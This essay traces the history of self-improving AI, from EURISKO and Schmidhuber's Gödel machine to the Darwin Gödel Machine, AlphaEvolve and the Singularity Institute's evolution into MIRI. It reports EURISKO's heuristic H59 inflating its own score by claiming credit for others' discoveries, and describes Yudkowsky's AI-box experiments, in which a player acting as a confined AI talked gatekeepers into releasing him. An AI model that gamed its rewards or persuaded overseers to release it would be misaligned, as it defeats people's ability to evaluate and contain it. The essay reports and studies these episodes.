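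The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In a typical tournament battle the opponent lost all of its twenty or so big ships, while EURISKO still had 46 left. EURISKO won the 1981 national championship in San Mateo, California, although Lenat had never played before. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and EURISKO won again, helped by a general lesson from the year before, that nearly extreme designs tend to do best. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers then threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time.

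EURISKO had mostly found loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on the crew cut its size to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still a full crew. Lenat thought this was a fair way to win a game but doubted that a real navy could learn much from it.

He also did much of the work himself. About every twelve hours of running time, he read the results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He credited himself with 60 per cent of the 1981 win and EURISKO with 40 per cent, and wrote that neither could have won alone. EURISKO's victories are therefore weak evidence of how a self-improving program performs without supervision.

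EURISKO's results were less encouraging when it judged its own heuristics. One new heuristic, H59, quickly reached almost the highest possible Worth. Lenat examined it excitedly and found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule produced a valuable conjecture. Heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any ordinary safeguard against this, so he eventually put a small part of the program where the rest could not change it. Another heuristic recommended deleting every heuristic that the machine had written, but it was among the first deleted, which limited the damage.

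### Why progress stopped

Lenat came to think that AM had worked largely by luck. It represented each concept as a short Lisp program that checked whether something was an example of that concept. The program for "set of sets" checked that a thing was a set and that all its members were sets. Replacing "set" with "list" gives lists of lists, which is also a sensible idea. Lisp is so close to mathematics that small blind changes to short programs often produce good mathematics. As AM went on, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same kind of change usually produced nonsense.

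Heuristics had this problem from the start, because the conditions or actions of a single heuristic could run to more than a page of Lisp. Lenat divided them among dozens of specialised slots, which reduced the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. Small changes then produced useful heuristics again. He and John Seely Brown diagnosed the difficulty in a 1984 paper, "Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work", which argued that the programs owed much of their success to the language in which a person had expressed the problem.

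To keep improving, a program must therefore keep improving that language as well. EURISKO invented new kinds of slot only rarely, about one for every seven heuristics. In 500 hours on mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts and found 11 valuable heuristics, none of them both powerful and specific to the field. The feedback loop existed, but the gains were too small to sustain another round. This was the second of the four outcomes the Georgetown workshop described four decades later.

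The failure is weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, since EURISKO changed code with hardly any understanding of what the code was for. It is better evidence that letting a program edit itself is not enough to cause one. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, noted that AM had made superintelligent machines seem close, but that no automated super-mathematicians followed. He credited Lenat with at least going back to explain the problem, which was unusual in AI. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University still called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed. The explanation above is therefore mainly Lenat's own.

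### Schmidhuber's proof-seeking machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, approached self-improvement through theory. His 1987 thesis in Munich was about learning to learn, in which a program improves its own learning method and can then use the better method to improve it again. He continued this work at IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute where Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, did his doctorate. In 2003 Schmidhuber proposed a machine that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would be an improvement, whereas EURISKO had kept changes that seemed to work.

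Schmidhuber named the Gödel machine after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed how a mathematical system can make statements about itself. *Gödel Machines* describes a program that starts with axioms, or formal assumptions, about its hardware, its own code and what it is trying to maximise, usually expected future reward. Part of the program searches for a proof that rewriting the code would increase expected reward. When it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may change any part of the code and even remove the proof searcher, as Schmidhuber noted in his historical essay *2006* (2007).

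Suppose such a machine has 1,000 seconds left and earns a point for each list it sorts. It spends half its time sorting and half searching for proofs. Its present routine takes 10 seconds per list, so if the search finds nothing, it will sort another 50. A possible rewrite would install a 4-second routine and drop the proof search. Installation would take 100 seconds, leaving 900 seconds in which the machine could sort 225 lists.

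That is a big improvement on 50, but not yet a reason to switch. If another 200 seconds of searching would turn up a 2-second routine, the machine could sort 10 lists while it searched, spend 100 seconds on installation and then sort 350 more, 360 in total. It therefore has to prove that switching now is better than continuing to search, allowing for whatever it might find later. This would be easy if the axioms included a minimum of 4 seconds for any routine on this hardware, because waiting would then only waste time. Schmidhuber calls the rewrite "globally optimal" because a machine with such a proof cannot be settling for a minor improvement that blocks a better one.

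Outside toy cases, the machine would probably never find a useful proof. Schmidhuber based the search on a method by the mathematician Leonid Levin, which runs every possible program side by side and gives shorter ones more time. In the method's simplest form, a program 100 bits long, or about a dozen typed characters, gets one part in 2 to the power of 100 of the total running time. If that program needed one second to produce the proof, the machine would have to run for about 10 to the power of 30 seconds, trillions of times the age of the universe. The method is still "asymptotically optimal", because that factor does not grow as the problems get harder.

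Faster search would not solve the other difficulty, which is that we can seldom write down axioms from which anything useful follows. No one knows how to prove, for example, that a coding program would do better with an extra tool for running tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that whether the tool helps depends on how the underlying language model was trained and what it is working on, and that a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. Schmidhuber argued in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that if no rewrite is provably useful and globally optimal, humans will not find one either. That may be true of rewrites that meet his standard, but engineers improve programs every day without meeting it, by trying a change and seeing whether it helps.

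### Tests instead of proofs

Large language models made trying changes much more productive. A model trained on a great deal of code can suggest an edit for a reason, whereas AM and EURISKO relied on short code and luck. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody had built a workable Gödel machine before programs based on such models appeared.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the Japanese company Sakana AI, drops the proofs. It starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model work on software. The model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the agent gave it just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round then goes as follows:

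1. The DGM picks a parent from its archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent's logs from earlier tests go to a language model, which proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The most promising agents get 200 in all.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it still works, even if it scored worse than its parent.

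After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of changes to existing Python projects, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The DGM had made the agent's editing tool more precise and changed the agent to try a task several times and use a model to choose the best attempt. These are sensible ideas that a human engineer might well have had. On SWE-bench, the DGM's best agent did about as well as the best open-source agent designed by people, but worse than the best commercial ones.

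Zhang and colleagues ran a version of the DGM in which the original agent wrote all the modifications. Its gains soon tapered off, while the full DGM continued to improve. Yudkowsky's Intel test calls for this sort of comparison, since only the quality of the tool doing the research changed. The result is fairly good evidence that the agents got better at improving themselves, not just at the test. The researchers also tried always building on the latest agent, without an archive, and this did worse because one bad change could spoil everything after it. In the full DGM, the best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents.

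The improvements also worked with other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19 per cent and the evolved one 59.5 per cent. With OpenAI's o3-mini the gain was smaller, from 23 to 33 per cent. So the DGM had learned something about using language models in general, but how much it helped depended on the model.

The DGM edits the scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and procedures around the model, but it cannot change the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. It also cannot edit the procedure that maintains the archive and picks the parents. Zhang and colleagues say the design could in principle extend to an agent that rewrites its own training code, but they left this for later because training a model costs so much. Even without training, one SWE-bench run took about two weeks and a lot of paid access to the models. The researchers did not know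 whether the agents would keep improving in a longer run.

### AlphaEvolve speeds up its own model

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in the same month, May 2025, does affect the training of its own model, though only indirectly. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluator that scores the result. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier program from its database and prompts Google's Gemini models to edit it, including other good attempts in the prompt. It then runs, scores and stores the new program, and repeats the process. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection, with the model supplying the mutations.

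Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent and beat it on about 20 per cent. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous method, from 1969. AlphaEvolve could use around 100 compute-hours to test a single candidate, but it needed only thousands of samples from its models, while its predecessor, FunSearch, had used millions.

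AlphaEvolve's most important result for self-improvement was speeding up a kernel, a small program that does one basic operation on an AI chip. The kernel multiplied large matrices during Gemini's training, and AlphaEvolve found a better rule for dividing the matrices into blocks. The rule made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve took days, whereas similar work had previously taken engineers months, according to Novikov and colleagues, or weeks, according to Google DeepMind's announcement (2025).

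Gemini had thus helped to shorten its own training by 1 per cent. If AlphaEvolve saved another 1 per cent with every new version of the model, it would take 69 versions to halve the training time, and Novikov and colleagues say that each turn of the loop takes months. They call the gains moderate. AlphaEvolve therefore did little for Gemini in 2025. A better Gemini seems to do more for AlphaEvolve, which performed clearly worse when they restricted it to a small model.

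AlphaEvolve also needs someone to write its evaluator. It can't be used on problems where no program can score an answer, which probably include choosing what to research. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that even in mathematics, experts spent many months discovering constraints and scoring rules that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. Lenat did a similar job when he read EURISKO's output each morning.

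### Later systems

The basic method soon spread beyond Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. According to Signal and Syntax (2026), an update on AlphaEvolve that Google DeepMind published on 7 May 2026 included results in genomics and the running of power grids. A summary by daily.dev adds that AlphaEvolve had improved circuits for Google's next AI chips and that the payments company Klarna had used it to double a model's training speed. That is a far larger gain than the 1 per cent for Gemini, although Klarna's code had probably received less expert attention.

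Other researchers have worked on the parts that the DGM left fixed. Hyperagents, a 2026 system, can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, which is close to what Lenat wanted from EURISKO's control loop. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how well all its descendants perform, and that Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools during a task. Both still work on the scaffold, but at least one group has gone further by combining an evolutionary search like AlphaEvolve's with continual retraining of the language model that proposes the edits. In 2025, Novikov and colleagues thought it was too early to tell how much this would help at AlphaEvolve's scale.

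## The Singularity Institute, founded to build a self-improving AI, 2000–2013

Lenat built EURISKO to make discoveries. Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted a similar program that would keep improving itself until it was more intelligent than people, and in 2000 he and two others founded the Singularity Institute to build one.

### An argument on a mailing list

Yudkowsky developed his ideas on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of libertarian technology enthusiasts who met mostly online in the 1990s. In November 1996, when he was 17, he wrote there that everything "goes to infinity" because a smarter being is better at inventing still smarter beings. The economist Robin Hanson objected that if each improvement is much harder than the last, smarter beings might take longer to improve themselves, and he thought we knew far too little to rule this out.

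Yudkowsky (1996) based his answer on Moore's law. He supposed that computing power doubles every two years, and that the researchers responsible are themselves programs running on the computers. Computing power would then double every two *subjective* years, meaning years as the researchers experience them. The first doubling would take two calendar years. The researchers would then think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Computing power would reach infinity after four years. Solomonoff had derived a similar infinity in 1985 but did not believe it would occur.

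The calculation doesn't refute Hanson's argument, because it assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each doubling took twice as many subjective years as the last, the extra speed would only offset the extra work, and computing power would go on doubling every two calendar years as before. The two men were still arguing about this in 2008, at much greater length.

Yudkowsky announced an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" in a message headed *Sites* (1996), two days after his reply to Hanson. He wanted to convince readers that they could not comprehend minds smarter than their own, and that it was futile to discuss life after the Singularity. If he was right, nobody could say much about whether the outcome would be good. He still drew from this argument an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible.

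Another message from that month, *Nanotechnology*, advertised the essay with a predicted date. The message put the human brain at 10^17 operations a second and the computers of the day at 10^12. Closing that 100,000-fold gap takes about 17 doublings, or 25 years at eighteen months each. Adding three years for the runaway gives roughly 2025. A later version of the essay, which Papworth (2005) quoted on her blog, gave 2021 instead, followed by his remark that he would like to do it sooner.

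### From forecast to plan

By about 1998 Yudkowsky had stopped relying on hardware trends. He told the list why he expected the Singularity: "Because I, personally, think I can do it." He thought humanity already had enough computing power, even if no field but his own made further progress. In June 1999 he called building the machine his "lifegoal". That October he posted a timeline of what he hoped would happen in July 2007. A body named the Singularity Institute would ask to use the world's spare computing power for a day, then announce that it was testing an AI, in a press release that avoided the word "Singularity".

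Yudkowsky (2000) set out his full scheme in *The Plan to Singularity*, published on 1 January. He argued that nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and that somebody had to build a superintelligence to prevent this before nanotechnological weapons were ready. He set a target of 2010 and said 2005 would be better. Good had given no reason for haste in 1965. Yudkowsky gave one, but it depended on a forecast about nanotechnology that was at least as uncertain as the one about AI.

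The plan began with Aicore, a free AI system that volunteers would build and companies would use to write and debug their software. Information technology made up half of all capital investment in the United States, so even a modest saving would attract an industry. Because the tools worked on source code, each improvement would also be a step towards a program that could improve its own code. The institute would eventually use what the industry had learned to build the seed AI, and would run it on rented supercomputers.

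Yudkowsky expected the institute to start with one or two full-time developers and later depend on Silicon Valley millionaires. In case of opposition, he wanted the programmers to keep copies of their work in several countries and be prepared to move the project to Australia or China if American laws became too inconvenient. If governments banned AI altogether, he thought the programmers might have to continue anonymously.

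This is good evidence of motive, because Yudkowsky gave his reasons before the institute existed, and self-improvement was central to them. He did hope to win over rich donors, but a plan to evade the government was unlikely to reassure them.

In February 2000 Yudkowsky's followers got their own mailing list, SL4. The name stood for "Shock Level Four", the top of his scale for how alarming people find an idea about the future. He wrote that an idea one level beyond what people are used to makes them enthusiastic, but a gap of four levels "can get you burned at the stake". On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky, the internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) incorporated the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in the state of Georgia. Its stated purpose, which Issa Rice's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* takes from the tax forms, was to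 "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In a 2001 notice, Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky said the long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching the seed AI that would become the first AI beyond human level.

By then the founders no longer intended to start an industry or publish their code. Instead, a private team would build the seed AI in three stages, because Yudkowsky thought his improved theory might make this possible with fewer resources.

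Brandon Reinhart's *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's review of the institute's tax filings, shows that it had about $32,000 in the bank at the end of 2004. The institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants from 2002 to 2005. He later received a salary, but Reinhart judged that he could have earned a fair amount more as a software developer. This makes it hard to explain the institute as an attempt to make money.

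### What the seed AI would understand about itself

Yudkowsky posted a half-finished first version of "Coding a Transhuman AI" in September 1998. Yudkowsky (1998) listed "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps" among its alternative titles, using "Power" to mean a superintelligence. When he released version 2.0a in May 2000, he told the Extropians, "The theory of general intelligence has arrived."

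A seed AI was supposed to understand the code it rewrote, whereas EURISKO had changed an AND to an OR without knowing what the AND was for. Yudkowsky's remedy was a set of "domdules", or domain modules, each of which would let the AI think about one kind of thing. A domdule for source code would have four abilities:

- *Represent*: hold a model of the code, with its functions, variables and the connections between them.
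- *Notice*: spot simple facts, for example that two routines do nearly the same job.
- *Understand*: connect those facts to goals, so that the AI knows what a piece of code is for.
- *Invent*: start from a goal and design code that achieves it.

He called this a "codic cortex", by analogy with the visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight. People have no equivalent for code, and in *The Plan to Singularity* he compared a human programmer to a blind painter who has to paint a picture one pixel at a time. A program with one might therefore be much less intelligent than a person in general and still have an advantage at programming, the skill it would need to improve itself.

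In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) gave a second reason why the AI could start below human level. Evolution can't plan, so each part of a mind had to be immediately useful for some other reason. Animals therefore had elaborate senses and memories long before general intelligence evolved. Human designers can build crude versions of all the parts together. The result might be a "complete but imbecilic mind", but its makers could use whatever intelligence it had to help build the rest.

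He divided such a mind into five levels, from the bottom up: ordinary code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He insisted on many specialised parts because he believed AI had failed by looking for a single principle of intelligence, a habit he called "physics envy".

He argued that people share nearly all of this machinery. If an eye needed five genes, and each occurred independently in 20 per cent of people, only one person in 3,125 would inherit all five and be able to see. Complicated organs therefore have to be almost identical throughout a species, and whatever makes one person cleverer than another must be a small variation on that shared design. He concluded that AI researchers should study what separates a human from an amoeba. This fits Good's guess about the cost of a baby Newton.

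Much of the design looks wrong today. The most capable systems are neural networks that learn most of their abilities from a fairly simple training process and a lot of data. Yudkowsky had ruled out such an approach, and wrote that the most anyone should have claimed for early neural networks was that they resembled an earthworm's brain. Good had expected a large neural network, which was closer. But Yudkowsky's idea of starting with a general mind of poor quality now looks more accurate than the rest of his design, since language models could do a little of nearly everything before they could do much of it well.

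The institute was also very far from having a program that rewrites itself. In an August 2001 message to the SL4 mailing list, Yudkowsky (2001) listed the first two milestones for seed AI. The first was to get the parts working separately. The second was to get them working together to produce one "choreographed" thought, with the programmers arranging every step in advance.

### Flare

Yudkowsky proposed to invent a suitable language for the programmers, called Flare. Programs, their data and the record of what they were doing at any moment would all be in XML, a format that labels each item with tags and makes it easy to add more. For example, a programmer or another program could attach a note to a routine that converts pounds to dollars, saying that the exchange rate is out of date, and everything that already used the routine would still work. Yudkowsky thought that people reason by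 noting arbitrary facts about things, so a language that allowed this would be closer to human thought. He also thought that programs written in it would be easier for an AI to examine.

He planned several versions of Flare. Flare Zero would leave out rarely used features, Flare One would support code that examines itself, and programs in Flare Three would be, in effect, thoughts in the AI's mind. He recorded that in the early hours of 28 April 1999 he saw a path from Flare to a compiler that optimises itself, and from there to the Singularity. By 2008 he was using an ordinary optimising compiler as his example of an improvement that happens once and then stops.

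When Yudkowsky described Flare in the plan, it consisted of half a megabyte of notes, and he apologised for promoting software that did not exist. Yudkowsky (2001) announced the project's official start in July 2001, with a programmer named Dmitriy Myshkin in charge. The institute cancelled it in 2003. Staff later explained to Karnofsky (2011), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that Yudkowsky had decided Flare was the wrong problem to solve.

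### The date that passed

In 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky guessed that the institute's seed AI would "go critical" between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, according to his entry in an online archive of failed AI predictions. The archive credits the guess to his long paper *Creating Friendly AI* but took it from a later essay that quoted him, so the wording may not be exact.

The dates do match what Yudkowsky had published himself, but *The Plan to Singularity* set 2010 as a deadline. He said explicitly that it was not the most likely date, and that he chose it because nanotechnology might be ready soon afterwards. By 2001 he seems to have expected to meet it. People often come to believe in deadlines they set themselves, and he had a further motive to believe in this one because he thought everything depended on meeting it.

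No seed AI had gone critical by 2010 or by 2020. The nanotechnological weapons were not developed either, so the race that had justified the hurry never took place. Yudkowsky's 2001 forecast had underestimated the difficulty of AI. In the 2002 paper, he proposed a rule that problems in AI are always harder than they look, even after allowing for the rule.

### Why Yudkowsky stopped hurrying

*The Plan to Singularity* describes an AI that improves itself until "it can decide what to do next". Leaving such an important decision to the machine makes sense if any sufficiently intelligent mind works out what is right and does it, because a superintelligence would then be a better judge than its makers. According to Rice, Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality.

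Yudkowsky told this story in blog posts written years later, and the older documents don't show an abrupt change. The word "Friendly" was in the institute's purpose from the start. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) already left open whether a mind beyond human level would be benevolent or malevolent, and described design features meant to make it benevolent. Designing those features was at first a sensible precaution in a project whose main aim was speed, and later became the main problem.

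The institute's 2010 paper on catastrophic risk gives a short version of the argument. An AI could be dangerous without hating people, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy and materials, which people need to live. We also can't expect the AI to grow out of a bad goal. Yudkowsky and colleagues imagined offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He would refuse it because he doesn't want people to die, and taking it would lead to deaths. Similarly, an AI that can foresee the effects of rewriting itself will avoid changes that would give it different goals, whether its current goals are good or bad and however intelligent it becomes.

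Yudkowsky still believed that AI would improve itself explosively, but he now saw this as a reason to wait rather than hurry. If intelligence brought morality with it, an intelligence explosion would soon produce a mind wise and powerful enough to prevent every other disaster. But if it did not, the first machine might become too powerful to correct before anyone noticed what was wrong with its goals, so its makers would have to get them right before they started.

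In 2002, Yudkowsky tested whether people could keep an AI confined until it had proved itself. He played the AI in a typed conversation, while another member of the community played a gatekeeper who only had to refuse to release him. Two gatekeepers let him out that year, and a third did in 2005. He kept the conversations secret, and three volunteers from his own circle are a small and unusual sample. Still, Vinge had predicted in 1993 that a confined superintelligence would talk its way out, and Yudkowsky did so with ordinary human intelligence.

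Someone would also have to decide what the goals should be. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) offered an answer, which he warned would be out of date by late June. The 2010 paper explains the reasoning behind this kind of answer. Fixing today's values permanently would be a mistake, because an AI with the moral values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. An AI should instead do what we would have asked of it if we knew everything it knows, thought as fast as it does, and could consider many more moral arguments.

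Two assumptions in this programme look doubtful. The Gandhi argument works only for an AI that can predict how changing its code will affect its goals. A seed AI would be worst at this when making its first changes, because it would then be least capable. The self-modifying program EURISKO regularly damaged itself. Yudkowsky and colleagues also hoped to get strong guarantees about an AI's motives by inspecting its code, just as inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue shows that it searches for winning positions. Nobody can yet read a large neural network's goals from its weights in this way.

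The new policy did affect what the institute was willing to do. In February 2011 Karnofsky suggested that staff with real insight into AI should be able to sell something harmless, such as speech recognition or translation software. The institute replied that publishing generally useful ideas about AI could be dangerous, because others might use them to build an unfriendly AI first. This reasoning also gave the institute an excuse for having no product to sell, and Karnofsky was sceptical. He thought the profits and the discipline would outweigh the risk.

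### Goertzel and the case for building

Some people at the institute did not accept that safety theory had to come first. In September 2007 Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had edited the book in which *Levels of Organization* was to appear, became its director of research. He ran a company called Novamente and wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do.

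In July 2008 he started OpenCog, an open-source project to develop an architecture for such a mind, with support from Novamente and the institute. Google's summer programme for student programmers paid for 11 interns. OpenCog in some ways revived the January 2000 plan for volunteers to build the AI in public. The institute had given up that approach within months of opening, and its later concern about dangerous knowledge made the approach harder to defend.

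Goertzel also expected the Singularity, but thought researchers would learn how to make AI safe by building early versions and studying how they behaved. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, he spoke about reaching beneficial AGI through virtual pets and robot children. In October 2010, as his time at the institute was ending, he published an essay, "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)". The idea was that anyone who built an advanced AGI without a proven theory of Friendliness would very probably destroy humanity. Goertzel complained that nobody at the institute had written down a rigorous argument for it.

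Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about the speed of takeoff. If an AI spends years at the level of a pet or a child, its makers can find out what goes wrong and fix it. If it goes from that level to superintelligence in a week, their experience with the earlier stage will be of little use. The institute's 2010 paper argued that an explosion might be sudden, because plenty of cheap hardware could be available by the time somebody wrote the software. But it also said that the rate was hard to estimate and that easy improvements would probably come first. On that evidence, Goertzel had no better grounds for confidence than Yudkowsky, and he could do more harm if he was wrong.

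### Karnofsky's doubts

GiveWell recommends charities on the basis of evidence. Several readers asked what it thought of the Singularity Institute, and it first responded publicly in *Singularity Summit* (2010). In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed the institute's staff. The institute was spending about $500,000 a year and had received $250,000 over the past year from the investor Peter Thiel. The staff hoped one day to build a Friendly AI, a project that might cost several million dollars a year, but said they were still laying the groundwork. One of the main questions was how a program could keep changing its own source code without changing its overall goal.

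Karnofsky agreed that an unfriendly AI could destroy humanity and that a friendly one would be enormously valuable, but he doubted that the institute's team would make much difference. It had few achievements that would impress outsiders, and the experts best placed to judge its arguments mostly ignored them. The staff pointed to Thiel and to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who had spent several days looking for someone with a good rebuttal without finding one.

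Some supporters had told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of saving the world would justify a donation. He rejected this argument because it would support any project whose claimed benefits were large enough, and the institute's staff said they didn't rely on it either. He and Tallinn corresponded about the institute that spring. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, joined their first phone call.

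In May 2012 Karnofsky published a much longer criticism, "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)", on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky had started three years before. Part of it repeated his doubts about the team, but his most interesting argument was about the kind of machine the institute had in mind. Yudkowsky pictured an agent, a program that acts on the world to achieve a goal. Karnofsky thought a powerful AI could be a tool instead. Google Maps, for example, works out a route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. People could use a more powerful tool in the same way without first solving the problem of what goals to give it. He also thought it would be extremely dangerous to switch on an agent just because a theory predicted it would be Friendly, since the theory might be wrong.

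Yudkowsky replied that we can trust a map program because we know exactly what makes a route good. A program that planned a cure for a disease, he argued, could produce a plan too complicated for people to check. It would choose the plan by predicting its effects on the world, so somebody would still have to specify which effects are better. His argument is good for plans that nobody can check, but weaker for the many useful answers that are easier to check than to find.

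Later events partly supported both men's views. The first widely useful AI systems answered questions and left people to act on the answers, as Karnofsky had hoped. But companies then turned these systems into agents, because customers will pay more for a program that does the work than for one that recommends how to do it.

There was less disagreement about the state of the organisation. Luke Muehlhauser, who had become executive director in November 2011, replied that when he arrived as an intern that April he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate, because he had seen the institute from the inside and "it wasn't pretty". In 2009 an intern had discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, when the institute's yearly income was little more than $600,000. Karnofsky's doubts did not last. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he went on to lead, gave the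 institute $500,000 in 2016 and larger sums later.

### Four purposes and a new name

American charities must state their purpose on their tax forms. Rice collected the institute's statements, which show its founders' original aim gradually disappearing.

| Years | Stated purpose | What the change dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" | – |
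| From 2007 | "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" | The word "Friendly" |
| 2010–2012 | Develop "the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence", foster a research community and help humanity survive new technology | The promise to build the AI |
| From 2013 | "ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact" | Any mention of self-improvement |

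The 2007 wording still describes a project to build something. It introduced the term "Artificial General Intelligence", which Goertzel had done much to popularise, a few months before he became director of research. "Safe" and "stable" are weaker than "Friendly", since a machine could be both without benefiting anyone.

The 2010 statement made the larger change, as the institute now promised theory and help for other researchers. By 2013 it assumed that smarter-than-human intelligence was coming, whoever made it, and wanted to influence how it turned out. The full text, reproduced in Civic Intelligence's *Machine Intelligence Research*, lists research first, then raising awareness and giving advice, and finally building such an intelligence "as necessary". The opening line still appears in MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), the filing for 2024.

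The institute's leaders still believed in self-improving AI, as they had in 2000, but they no longer thought that they should be the ones to set off an intelligence explosion, at least not soon. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) opens by predicting that machines will recursively improve their own intelligence once they are better than people at designing AI. In 2013, the institute dropped the term "self-improving" from its stated purpose, but in February of that year it also published Muehlhauser's book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*.

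On 30 January 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It had agreed to sell the Singularity Summit the month before, and now concentrated on mathematics. Its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection, in November 2012, covered questions such as how a program can reason reliably about itself. Spending fell from $1.3 million in 2012 to $700,000 in 2013, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, even though income rose slightly.

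The institute's old name had become a nuisance. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the interviewer recalls that his 2008 conversation with Yudkowsky went badly because he had mistaken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil. On his website, Yudkowsky complains that the word "Singularity" has picked up "all sorts of unsavory connotations" since the institute opened, and tells readers to forget it. He adds that the kind he works on has little to do with Moore's law, although in 1996 he had told Hanson that a recursive Moore's law was all you needed.

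## Would self-improvement run away? The arguments from 2008 onward

In November 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky resumed an argument they had begun twelve years earlier on the Extropians' mailing list. Over the next few weeks they posted dozens of essays on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for, about whether an AI could improve itself so fast that one small group would end up far ahead of everyone else. They called such rapid self-improvement "foom". Yudkowsky's institute later collected the posts in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

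Hanson also expected machine intelligence to speed up growth enormously, but he thought the whole economy would speed up together. Yudkowsky thought a single project could take off by itself, starting from a few important insights.

### A few insights or thousands

Hanson opened with a business plan for an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. The company plans to spend millions improving them, keeping the main results to itself, until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. He accepted that tools sometimes improve one another in this way, but wrote that such bursts of improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

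Yudkowsky commented that he would distrust an UberTool that talked about return on investment, because people who really believed in their plan wouldn't talk about it. This standard is probably too strict, since it makes every AI company with outside investors look insincere.

Hanson then gave a real example, the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Few teams have ever had such a lead in such a general technology, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson doubted that even a trip to the future would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools, he wrote, need a few key insights and also "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate in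 a large community of people who build and use the tools.

Yudkowsky answered in a post titled "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". He argued that the mouse helped Engelbart's engineers write and share documents but didn't make them smarter, and that their brains still did nearly all the work. He defined "recursivity" as the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next effort. He expected an AI that could rewrite the part of itself that thinks to be far more recursive than Engelbart's team. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs should have a bigger cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools.

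Yudkowsky's main evidence was human evolution. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's but has much the same plan, and natural selection produced both by blind trial and error. Yet chimpanzees have almost no technology, while people have been to the Moon. He concluded that modest changes in a mind's design can make a huge difference to its abilities. Hanson objected that ideas such as "recursion" and "insight" had not been tested against much data, and preferred the concepts economists already used to explain past growth.

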